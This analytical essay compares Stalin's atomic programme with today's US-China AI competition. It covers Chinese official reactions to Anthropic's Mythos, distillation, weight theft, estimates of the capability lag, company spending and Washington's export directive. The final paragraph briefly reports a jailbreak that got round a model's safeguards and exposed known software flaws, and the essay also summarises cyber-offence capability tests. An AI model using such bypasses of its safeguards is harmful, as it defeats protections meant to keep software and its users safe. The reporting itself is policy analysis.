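Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. People often call this China's Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the timing makes a connection plausible. But the plan's target was thirteen years away, so it was not a crash programme, and the government could have admired AlphaGo without feeling threatened by it.

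When OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese regulators treated it mainly as a problem of speech. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes this in *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 ChinaTalk podcast. ChatGPT fitted into work the regulators were already doing. Between 2021 and 2023 they dealt first with recommendation algorithms, then with faked images and video, and then with AI-generated text and pictures, each time out of concern about what people might read or see.

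R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025, shocked Washington more than Beijing, but it also affected Chinese policy. Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers describe it as the start of a new policy cycle, in which China adopted AI faster and gained confidence that it could lead in governing the technology. Officials pushed harder because of success at home, not fear of a rival. The Soviet comparison leaves out this motive because Stalin's physicists had no such success to show him before 1945.

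On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, according to the news site Retraction Watch. The release was closer to Hiroshima than anything before it in one respect, because a government that distrusts American companies can have its own mathematicians check the proofs. But a proof doesn't threaten anyone, and a government can't use one to extract concessions from another country.

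Mythos is the closest match, because it was the first of these systems with obvious military value. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and said it could find and exploit software flaws by itself. One flaw it found, in the widely used video library FFmpeg, was 16 years old. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave a limited version to a group of companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could repair their own systems. By May the National Security Agency, which conducts much of America's electronic spying, was testing it too, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026).

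Even so, Mythos lacked some of what made Hiroshima convincing. Outsiders could read about the model but not use it, and specialists disagreed about how large an advance it was. Anthropic was also not part of the US government, and had recently been in a public confrontation with the Department of War.

### How Chinese officials reacted to Mythos

The first Chinese reactions came from the technology press and from analysts, and few of them doubted Anthropic's claims. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* collects several from April 2026. An anonymous security researcher joked that if it was all true, half the people in the profession should jump into a river. Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC pointed out that Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies run much of the same open-source software in which Mythos had found serious flaws. The companies in Glasswing would learn of the flaws and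 fix them, while Chinese firms would have to find them alone and would be exposed for longer.

Chinese officials were slower to show what they thought. Sheehan said in the May podcast that people who dealt with different parts of the Chinese bureaucracy had given him contradictory accounts. Some officials treated Mythos as one more hacking tool in a familiar field, while others seemed badly shaken and wanted to talk. He said he had no inside information, but his impression was that the Americans had put AI on the agenda for that month's summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Julian Gewirtz, who had directed China policy on the National Security Council under President Biden, agreed that Mythos had changed minds in Washington. Trump's officials had mocked AI safety until they were briefed on the model. So the clearest early effect of Mythos on a government was on the American one.

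In June, Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank with close ties to the state security ministry, set out a fuller Chinese view in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026). Li called Glasswing an exclusive club and argued that technological self-reliance was now a matter of China's fundamental national interests, and that a total cut-off from advanced models, chips and technical standards would gravely threaten the country's security. This sounds much like Stalin's objection to an American monopoly, but Li's proposals were mostly about governance. Li argued that China should take the chance to build a better system of regulation than the West had and offer it to other countries.

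By August, Chinese officials were worried enough to draw up countermeasures, such as sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted against Chinese ones. Bloomberg reported that they saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and wanted to know why Anthropic would not let China use Mythos for ordinary purposes. The Standard summarises the report in *China fears US uses AI models as weapons ahead of Xis visit*. The officials had no immediate plans to use the countermeasures. Xi was due in the United States on 24 September and wanted a reasonably friendly atmosphere.

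At the end of August, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster accused Anthropic of bad behaviour. The account, which the government often uses to signal its thinking, said that before serious talks on AI, the United States would have to prove that its own companies faced the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. The post also demanded a distinction between real security threats and "mere technological competition", as quoted in Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

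Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was the most senior official to write about Mythos. His ministry is China's main civilian intelligence service and secret police. On 13 September 2026 he published a signed article in *China Cyberspace*, the internet regulator's journal. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that the article named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in both Chinese and English. Chen wrote that the models marked a point at which AI was making it much easier to find software flaws and write malware, putting China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

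Chen discussed the two models under hacking, the second of six risks he listed. The first was political, that enemies of the Communist Party could use AI to produce rumours and hostile propaganda cheaply and in bulk. The other four were espionage and data leaks, foreign restrictions on technology, the use of algorithms in governing society, and the effect of AI on war. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen left out China's own use of AI for hacking. In the English-language state press, China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported his warning about hacking but, unlike Chen, named neither model and attributed the new abilities to "some countries and organizations".

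Chen wanted government departments to coordinate better and to review AI security more strictly. He asked for a national platform to monitor risks and give early warning, faster work on AI laws, and more research into basic principles, chips and software. He also endorsed mobilising resources nationwide. In Cowhig's English translation (*PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026), that endorsement appears in a summary of Xi's existing policy, next to an instruction to concentrate on practical applications. The day after Chen's article came out, the internet regulator published a new version of its guidance on AI risks, which lists loss of control over AI as a core danger.

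Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb within two weeks of Hiroshima. Five months after Mythos, by contrast, China's security minister was asking for a monitoring platform and laws. He did not propose a programme to build an equivalent model, at least in print.

The last qualification matters because a crash programme would probably be secret, as Stalin's was. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* notes that China has run large secret projects before, including the nuclear, missile and satellite programme known as "Two Bombs, One Satellite", and that a model is easier to hide than a factory. Nobody outside China has a confident estimate of how much compute it has.

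Still, some of the Chinese government's visible behaviour would be odd for a government in a hurry. Gewirtz said in May that regulators, fearing dependence on an American supplier, were stopping Chinese laboratories from buying the Nvidia chips they wanted. In July the developer of Kimi K3, one of the strongest Chinese models, released its weights publicly, apparently without much official scrutiny, so anyone with enough chips can run and modify it. Reuters had reported earlier that month that regulators were considering restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models, so this tolerance may not last.

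ChinaTalk's staff tried to predict what the Chinese government would do once a Chinese company built its own equivalent of Mythos. They considered an open release, a staged release that began with ministries and trusted firms, and a takeover in which the state kept the real model for itself. Four of them put the chance of a takeover at 10, 15, 20 and 45 per cent, a range that suggests how uncertain the question is. Even a takeover would begin only after a private company had succeeded, whereas Stalin had no private company to take over in 1945.

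### One large shock or many small ones

A government could match Stalin's effort even if AI never has its Hiroshima. It may shrug off each event and still grow a little more alarmed every time, until it is making that effort without having decided to on any one day. It is also possible that without such a shock there will be no crash response.

The Soviet record favours the first view. Between 1941 and 1945 Stalin received many smaller signals, including the MAUD report, Flyorov's letter and the material from Fuchs. The project grew slowly over that period and was still small in the summer of 1945. If the signals had added up to something like Hiroshima, it should have been large by then. But those signals were secret, they arrived during a war for survival, and Beria distrusted the people sending them. Public events in peacetime might have a much greater cumulative effect.

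China's responses to AI advances have varied so far. Officials drew up a long-term plan after AlphaGo, wrote rules on content after ChatGPT, pushed for wider use after R1 and called for tighter security after Mythos. Sheehan sees in much of this a routine he calls "control, harness, govern", which the government had followed earlier with the internet. It first makes sure that a technology won't threaten the Party, then spreads it through the economy, and then deals with the social damage. A government following that routine can respond to many shocks without starting a sprint to AGI.

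Yet the smaller events have removed the kind of doubt that held Stalin back. Nobody in Beijing appears to think that AI is an American trick to waste China's money. Chen describes AI as the main arena of technological competition and a new arena of rivalry between major powers. Stalin needed Hiroshima partly to convince him that the bomb was real and important. China's leaders would not need the same convincing about AI, so a smaller shock might be enough to set off a response.

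The accumulation argument is probably right that a run of medium-sized events would raise budgets, but wrong that it would set off a crash programme. A government can raise its spending a little after each event. A crash programme requires its leader to decide that almost everything else can wait, and he can always put that decision off if the events are only medium-sized. An AI attack would be most likely to force the decision. If an American model shut down part of China's power grid, and everyone knew which government had used it, the event would have all four features of Hiroshima. But states usually try to make cyberattacks deniable, so China's leaders might still argue about who was responsible.

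### Whether announcing the project would be the signal

The Manhattan Project was secret, so it is a poor guide to how a rival would react to an announced project. Stalin knew about it only through spies, whom Beria suspected of passing on disinformation. Most of Stalin's reasons for holding back would not apply to China if Washington openly launched a national AGI project. Congress would have to vote for the money in public, so the project would be hard to mistake for disinformation. China is not fighting for survival against an invader, as the Soviet Union was in 1942. It also regards the United States as a rival, whereas the Soviet Union and the United States were then allies.

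However, an announcement would prove only that American leaders believed in AGI, not that they could build it. They have talked about AI as a race for years. A congressional commission has asked for a Manhattan Project, the energy secretary has declared one, and Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites some of this rhetoric and warns that the United States could provoke a race by acting on it, but also judges that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise found Chinese officials focused on spreading AI through their own economy in forms they could monitor and steer. Talk alone has evidently not been enough to start a race. Spending trillions of dollars and merging the leading laboratories would be far stronger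 evidence of what Washington intended, and would probably produce a larger hedge than Stalin's, but it is less clear that these steps would produce a crash programme before the project had results.

Holloway's view of Potsdam suggests that openness would help somewhat. He thinks Truman should have told Stalin plainly about the bomb and said the two countries would have to discuss it after the war, because this might have left less bitterness. But he doubts it would have stopped Stalin from building one, and he concedes that Stalin might have taken the news as a threat.

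A national project might provoke China most when it first succeeded. Because Mythos came from a private company, Chinese officials could treat it partly as a commercial matter, complaining that Anthropic wouldn't let them use it and preparing sanctions against American firms. If the US government had built the same model at a secure site, sanctions on a company would have been irrelevant, and Chinese officials would have had little reason to see the model as anything but a weapon. A national project would therefore make each later breakthrough look more like Hiroshima, even if the technology were no more dangerous than a company's.

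## How knowledge reached the rival

### How the Soviet Union learned to make a bomb

Soviet physicists learned the basic physics of the bomb openly. Yulii Khariton, who later ran the bomb-design bureau, worked at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge from 1926 to 1928, and Kapitsa worked there for thirteen years. Shamberg recounts that the Radium Institute in Leningrad built Europe's first cyclotron, which Kurchatov used for research. Soviet physicists also held four conferences on the nucleus between 1933 and 1939, which leading foreign physicists attended.

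The discovery of fission became public in January 1939, and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to stop his colleagues from publishing further results. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that he persuaded Enrico Fermi to keep quiet, but not Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris. In April the team published measurements showing that a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. A week later, the *New York Times* ran an article on the possibility of huge fission explosions.

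Rivals sometimes missed results that had been published. In 1940 Soviet physicists reported in an American journal, *Physical Review*, that graphite slows neutrons well. German physicists, who had measured graphite wrongly and given up on it, never found their mistake, so their reactors depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Szilard had persuaded Fermi not to publish the American measurements of graphite. Withholding them was one of the few clear successes for secrecy, although the Germans could have read the Soviet article. American physicists also published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, in 1940, but the Soviet programme did not use the article until 1943, after its spies had reported on plutonium.

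When American physicists did stop publishing, their silence alerted the Soviets to their secret work, as Flyorov's letter to Stalin shows. Ord dates the Soviet discovery to 1940, somewhat earlier than the letter, and doubts that the Americans could realistically have prevented it.

The spies' most useful reports corrected Soviet mistakes. Soviet physicists had assumed that a reactor would contain an even mixture of uranium and a moderator, the material that slows the neutrons. In 1940 they calculated that such a mixture would work only with enriched uranium, which they did not have, so reactors seemed out of reach. In March 1943 a spy, possibly Fuchs, reported that reactors could run on ordinary uranium. The physicists returned to the problem and almost immediately found the answer, which is to space lumps of uranium in a lattice inside the moderator. That month they also learned that a reactor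 would make plutonium and that plutonium would work in a bomb.

Fuchs delivered a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb in October 1945, and according to Carnegie Quarterly he also supplied a sketch with the important dimensions. Kurchatov couldn't tell his colleagues where such material came from, so he suggested promising ideas in meetings and seminars, and they did the research themselves. This worked because they were good enough to recognise a useful hint and test it.

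Ord gives the common estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes says it saved two, mainly because Kurchatov learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. Holloway estimates that without intelligence the Soviets would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952, about two or three years later than they did. Rhodes may give the spies a little too much credit. Kurchatov's physicists had not worked out by 1943 that plutonium should work, but they might have done so well before August 1945, since American, German and British physicists had all done so from theory alone by early 1941.

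In August 1945 the American government published much of what the spies had been stealing, which is why that date matters in Rhodes's estimate. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected his scientists to disperse after the war and talk about their work. He commissioned a public account, the Smyth Report, so that everyone would know which facts were no longer secret and he could prosecute anyone who revealed the rest. It came out on 12 August, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The report covered isotope separation, reactors and plutonium, but not implosion, the technique of compressing the plutonium with explosives until it detonates.

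The Soviet Union already knew most of what was in the Smyth Report, which mainly confirmed what spies had said. The exception was a sentence in the first edition about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and suppress the chain reaction. The censors had meant to leave this sentence out, and they cut it from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence and inferred from the cut that the problem was important.

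Ord considers the fact that a bomb was possible one of the most important secrets, although it is a single bit of information. He compares governments before Hiroshima to bidders in an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and only the winner gets anything. A government that puts the chance of success at *p*, the cost at *C* and the value of a bomb at *V* should go ahead only if *pV* is greater than *C*. Hiroshima raised *p* almost to 1 for every government, and Truman's announcement of the project's cost gave them an idea of *C*.

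But the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium. It tested its copy of the American bomb almost four years after Fuchs described the original, and in 1950 the CIA estimated that up to 460,000 people were working on the Soviet programme. Britain is an even better example that knowledge was not enough. Its physicists, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos as allies, so it had little need for spies, yet it tested its first bomb in 1952, three years after the Soviet Union.

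### How methods and models spread in AI

**Papers.** AI companies used to publish far more than they do now. OpenAI's 2020 paper on the language model GPT-3 gave the model's size, the mixture of text it was trained on and the compute used to train it. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left all of this out, citing competition and safety. The change is hard to measure across the field, but a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a hint. Among models released in November and December 2025, it has training compute figures for the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, but none for the American closed models GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

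The leading American methods are already more secret than they were in 2020, yet rivals still copy them quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts that several other laboratories had reasoning models within months, some trained with several times less compute. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first had done it. Ord's single bit of information is much the same idea.

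A follower that knows a method exists, or has even read a full description of it, must still experiment to make it work and then train a model, which might take three months. It also needs the compute for both. MiniMax and Zhipu, two leading Chinese developers, still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They would have little reason to do this if copying had already shown them what works.

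**Staff.** Researchers who change employers take know-how that never gets into papers, such as which promising ideas failed. Their new employer still has to supply the computers and the rest of the team. Epoch AI doubts that these moves help companies that are behind very much, because researchers move in both directions and the richest companies can outbid everyone else. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

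A follower can also train its own model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. To collect those outputs, it needs only an account with the company that sells the better model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models, and MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). About 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on much of a model's reasoning ability. When researchers distilled DeepSeek's R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters, the copy scored 72.6 per cent on a hard mathematics contest, against R1's 79.8. But a copy with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9, so the follower still needs a substantial model of its own.

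Sources disagree about how much Chinese progress depends on distilling American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of it rests on capabilities extracted from those models. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, says the effect has been oversold because distillation gives a model a good start in reasoning, but the big gains come from the follower's own reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts huge numbers of tasks and learns from its successes and failures. Customers also see only the better model's answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that distillation in the strict technical sense needs information about the model's workings that companies don't sell.

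Epoch AI's intermediate position fits the patchy evidence best. It thinks distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold or more, which is how much Anthropic outspent MiniMax and Zhipu combined in 2025.

Aschenbrenner fears that China will steal the weights of a trained model, which are a file of numbers. The file contains neither the training data nor the code used to make it, so it doesn't show the recipient how to build the next model. But the recipient can run the stolen model, modify it, and distil it with access to everything that paying customers can't see.

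The best evidence of how quickly copied weights become useful comes from models whose developers publish the weights. On 16 June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released the weights of GLM-5.2. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded them and ran the model on its own cloud servers, using Nvidia chips. It published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July, 22 days after the release.

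The sharpest difference from the Soviet case is that stolen model weights are a finished product. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a design, and the Soviet Union then spent almost four years building reactors and chemical plants to make the material the design required. At one byte per parameter, the precision CAISI used to run GLM-5.2, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A thief could be using it within days or weeks, but only with enough suitable chips.

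*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, emphasises that once a model's weights are public, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and the developer can neither withdraw the model nor see who is using it. At present, open release mostly transfers models out of China. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and the House committee found that American businesses already use them widely. An American national project would be very unlikely to publish its weights, so theft would be the main way for its rival to get them.

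A stolen AI model goes out of date as the leader keeps improving its own, whereas better American bomb designs did not make the Soviet bomb any less destructive.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers have tried to measure the lag, the time a follower takes to reach a capability the leader already has. They put the models on one scale, take the follower's score, and find the date when the leader first reached it. Epoch AI builds its scale by combining many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. CAISI uses a statistical method from educational testing that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. UK AISI measures only hacking ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) does too, using a version of Epoch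 AI's scale.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and US models | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, July 2026 | About 6 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 and closed models, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
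| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

By these measures, the followers are three to eight months behind, compared with four years for the Soviet Union, but the figures are less certain than they look.

One problem is converting a difference in scores into months. Epoch AI reports a four-month lag and an average gap of 8 points on its index. It also says the leading models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points is about seven months of progress. Epoch AI compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. So the same gap could be four, seven or more than eight months. The four-month figure is counted from when a closed model first reached the follower's level, so it can stay small even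 when the leader has just jumped ahead. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth curves to both sides' scores, since releases come in irregular steps.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the best American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart in performance, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). That gap is small, but it can't be compared with the other figures, which are in months, without knowing how long the leaders took to gain their last 2.7 per cent.

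The choice of test matters even more. Developers can train for public benchmarks, deliberately or not, because the questions are available. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9. But on a programming test that CAISI wrote and never published, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. The private tests are probably more accurate, which would put the lag at the upper end of the table or beyond it.

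Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking when Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026, although Axios' headline the next day was *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint test of its hacking ability a week later. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. Asked to exploit 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, it never gained the power to run any code on the target, which is the most serious result. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. That would make sense if American models refuse to write such attacks for outsiders, because a follower would then have no examples to copy.

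All of these tests also compare mainly released models, and the leading companies have stronger ones they haven't released. OpenAI used one of these unreleased models to produce its mathematics results in October 2026.

Today's lag doesn't show how fast China could catch up on its own. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese companies produce with their own people, data and chips from what they get from the United States, including distilled outputs, smuggled chips, spying and returning researchers. If the American share is large, cutting it off would lengthen the lag, and slowing American development would slow China too. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could put Chinese models up to nine months behind.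 That would be longer than most of the lags in the table, but much shorter than the Soviet Union's four years.

### What a national project could close

Distillation is the easiest channel to close, because a project can refuse to sell its model. The US government came close to doing this with private companies in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended access to its Mythos and Fable models worldwide after the Trump administration imposed export controls (Chang 2026, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*). The suspension did not last, and by November Anthropic was selling a newer version of Fable. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, many observers had predicted that withholding American models would end Chinese distillation. The article, written just after visits to most of the leading Chinese laboratories, objects that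 the accusations concerned three companies out of many.

Closing this channel would mean giving up revenue, a problem Groves didn't face because he had no customers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's sales at more than $65 billion a year, largely from programming and similar work. A government that took over the leading laboratories and stopped selling their models would have to replace that money, and it would lose the customers to whoever still sold good models, including some Chinese sellers.

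Protecting the weights is harder, and it is Aschenbrenner's main reason for a project. A list of measures in the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark includes making weights and algorithmic secrets hard to steal and tying models to particular hardware, so that a stolen copy would not run elsewhere. If tying models to hardware worked, it would remove the main difference between stealing a model and stealing a bomb design. Otherwise, guards have to stop every attempt, because a single theft passes on the whole model.

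Ideas are even harder to protect. Ord estimates that even with security like that of Los Alamos, key ideas would reach rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough. Chinese companies already take several months to match American models, even though American companies lack such security. Secrecy would therefore gain a project much time only if its ideas stayed secret for about two years.

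Ord admits that only the Soviet Union spied this successfully during the war, and that the reasons may have been unusual: it was an ally, and it could recruit from the many communists and sympathisers in Western universities. Soviet recruiters seldom offered physicists money and did better by appealing to the good of the world. Ord thinks a belief in open technology might play a similar role now. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone, and that Anthropic controlling it would be as bad as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) describes strong online support for Liu. Liu wasn't leaking anything, and he already works for the Chinese side, but an American researcher in a secret project who felt the same way could pass on its secrets, as Fuchs did.

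Secrecy also slows the research it protects. For two years the American atomic programme overlooked that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, until the British pointed it out. The MAUD report set out the British findings, but Lyman Briggs, who ran the American committee, filed his copy away without showing it to the scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British project, had to fly over to find out why nobody had answered. By then Soviet intelligence had a summary, so Moscow may have heard the findings slightly before the American scientists did. A secret national AGI project could still read everyone else's papers, but outsiders couldn't find its mistakes, and its own staff might not hear about mistakes their colleagues had made.

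The project could not stop a rival from learning that AGI was possible once outsiders had seen it work. It might hide a success for longer than Stalin did, because training a model, unlike testing a bomb, leaves no radioactive traces. But it would have to keep the model away from the public and avoid any use that a foreign government could recognise.

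## Companies, states and who decides to race

In August 1945 Stalin could start a crash atomic programme on his own authority. The Manhattan Project also belonged to a single owner, the federal government. President Roosevelt approved it on the advice of a handful of men, and Congress voted most of the money without knowing what it was for. No one has such control over AI. Private companies own the leading American models, pay for them, sell them to the public and compete to build better ones. The argument that a national AGI project would start a race has to account for the race already under way between these companies.

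### What the companies spend

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft build many of the largest data centres. All four train their own models, and all but Meta also rent computers to developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what the four plan to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. The figures are in billions of dollars, and the January figure for Microsoft is an estimate.

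| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

The Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, spread over five fiscal years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). *This WWII aviation program was more expensive than the Manhattan Project*, Ortiz's article about the B-29 bomber, puts the cost at about $36 billion in more recent dollars. Using the higher figure, the four companies spend as much as the entire project every eighteen days. Between January and October, they raised their spending plans for the year by roughly twice the project's cost.

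Shares of the economy are a fairer comparison, because the American economy is much bigger now. In its peak year the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of GDP, and only 1 per cent of federal spending because the government was also paying for the rest of the war. The four companies' planned spending is a little over 2 per cent of today's GDP of roughly $32 trillion, more than five times the project's peak share. The economics newsletter Apricitas also finds that the AI boom far exceeds both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme by this measure.

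Some of this money has little to do with AGI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, the companies build some of their data centres abroad, and much of the new computing power goes to serving customers. But even if only a fifth of the total went towards better models, that fifth would match the Manhattan Project at its peak.

The companies also answer to investors, which neither Stalin nor Roosevelt did. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card for the AI boom*, describes how investors reacted to the companies' results at the end of October. Google's parent, Alphabet, missed forecasts and its shares fell almost 13 per cent in a day, wiping out $500 billion of market value. Amazon's shares fell about 7 per cent. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, had gone from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year.

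Neither company cut its plans. Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply, which is a good reason to keep expanding. But a company that runs out of lenders has to stop building, whatever its chief executive believes about superintelligence. The Soviet finance ministry could not stop Beria's Committee by withholding money. Unlike the atomic race, a private race could therefore end in a financial crash.

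### Tooze's objection to the comparison

In a Financial Times column of October 2026, Tooze objects to the nuclear comparison mainly because of this difference. The Manhattan Project appeals to people who want to hurry, he argues, because it was brilliant science aimed at beating fascism, and serious men such as Robert Oppenheimer faced its moral dilemmas. The leading figures in AI are businesspeople with enormous conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn that AI could end humanity and ask for rules on how fast it develops, people immediately suspect them of trying to protect their own position. Tooze imagines a Cold War equivalent, a headline about missile makers fighting Wall Street over nuclear safety.

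He acknowledges that people made money from nuclear weapons. He cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of that went to private contractors, who worked hard to keep officials in Washington alarmed. But the Manhattan Project was state industrial policy, and it began an era of government-funded science on a huge scale.

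AI came out of search engines and advertising algorithms, after research budgets had moved from the public to the private sector. Technology companies first paid for it with their own cash. As costs grew, they turned to Wall Street, so AI's dangers are now tied to risky bonds and fragile financial engineering.

Tooze is right about ownership, which matters more here than who does the work. Private companies also worked on the atomic bomb. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, but it had no say over what happened to the plutonium and could not sell it. Anthropic, by contrast, decides what to train, what to charge and whom to refuse, unless the government steps in.

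Private ownership partly removes one cause of the Soviet response. Stalin feared that Washington would use its atomic monopoly against him in negotiations, and a foreign leader has less reason to fear this from a company selling subscriptions. This would help to explain why no American model has yet set off a Chinese crash programme.

However, the Soviet precedent is meant as a warning about what would happen if the US government took over AGI development. A national AGI project would remove the difference that Tooze describes. His objection therefore works well against officials who talk as though a new Manhattan Project were already under way, but much less well against critics who say that Washington shouldn't start one.

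### How far Washington controls the companies

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is currently the closest thing to a federal AI project. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. So far the mission has little in common with the Manhattan Project, to which the White House has compared it, because its purpose is to speed up science and it leaves the leading AI companies in private hands.

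The department has also used social media to call for a "new Manhattan Project" in AI, which Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* objects to. The companies have their own reasons to encourage such talk. The AI Now Institute points out that they present government support for their expansion as the way to reach AGI before China, which makes any restraint on them look unpatriotic. It adds that promoting national monopolies has not reliably made countries more competitive.

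The government is a small customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and a contract of that size is worth about one day of Anthropic's revenue. The Pentagon can do more harm by labeling a company a supply chain risk, which can drive away other customers who do business with the military. It gave Anthropic that label before the export restrictions of June 2026, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

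Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make companies fill the government's orders before anyone else's. President Biden used the act in a 2023 executive order to make developers report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. An administration that wanted to direct the companies' work could try to use the act much more broadly, though the companies would probably sue.

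The clearest test of the government's power began on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received an export control directive covering its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers. By its account, the government had in effect recalled a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

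The letter did not specify the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and the company thought they were overreacting. It had watched a demonstration in which the jailbreak exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other companies' models could find without a jailbreak.

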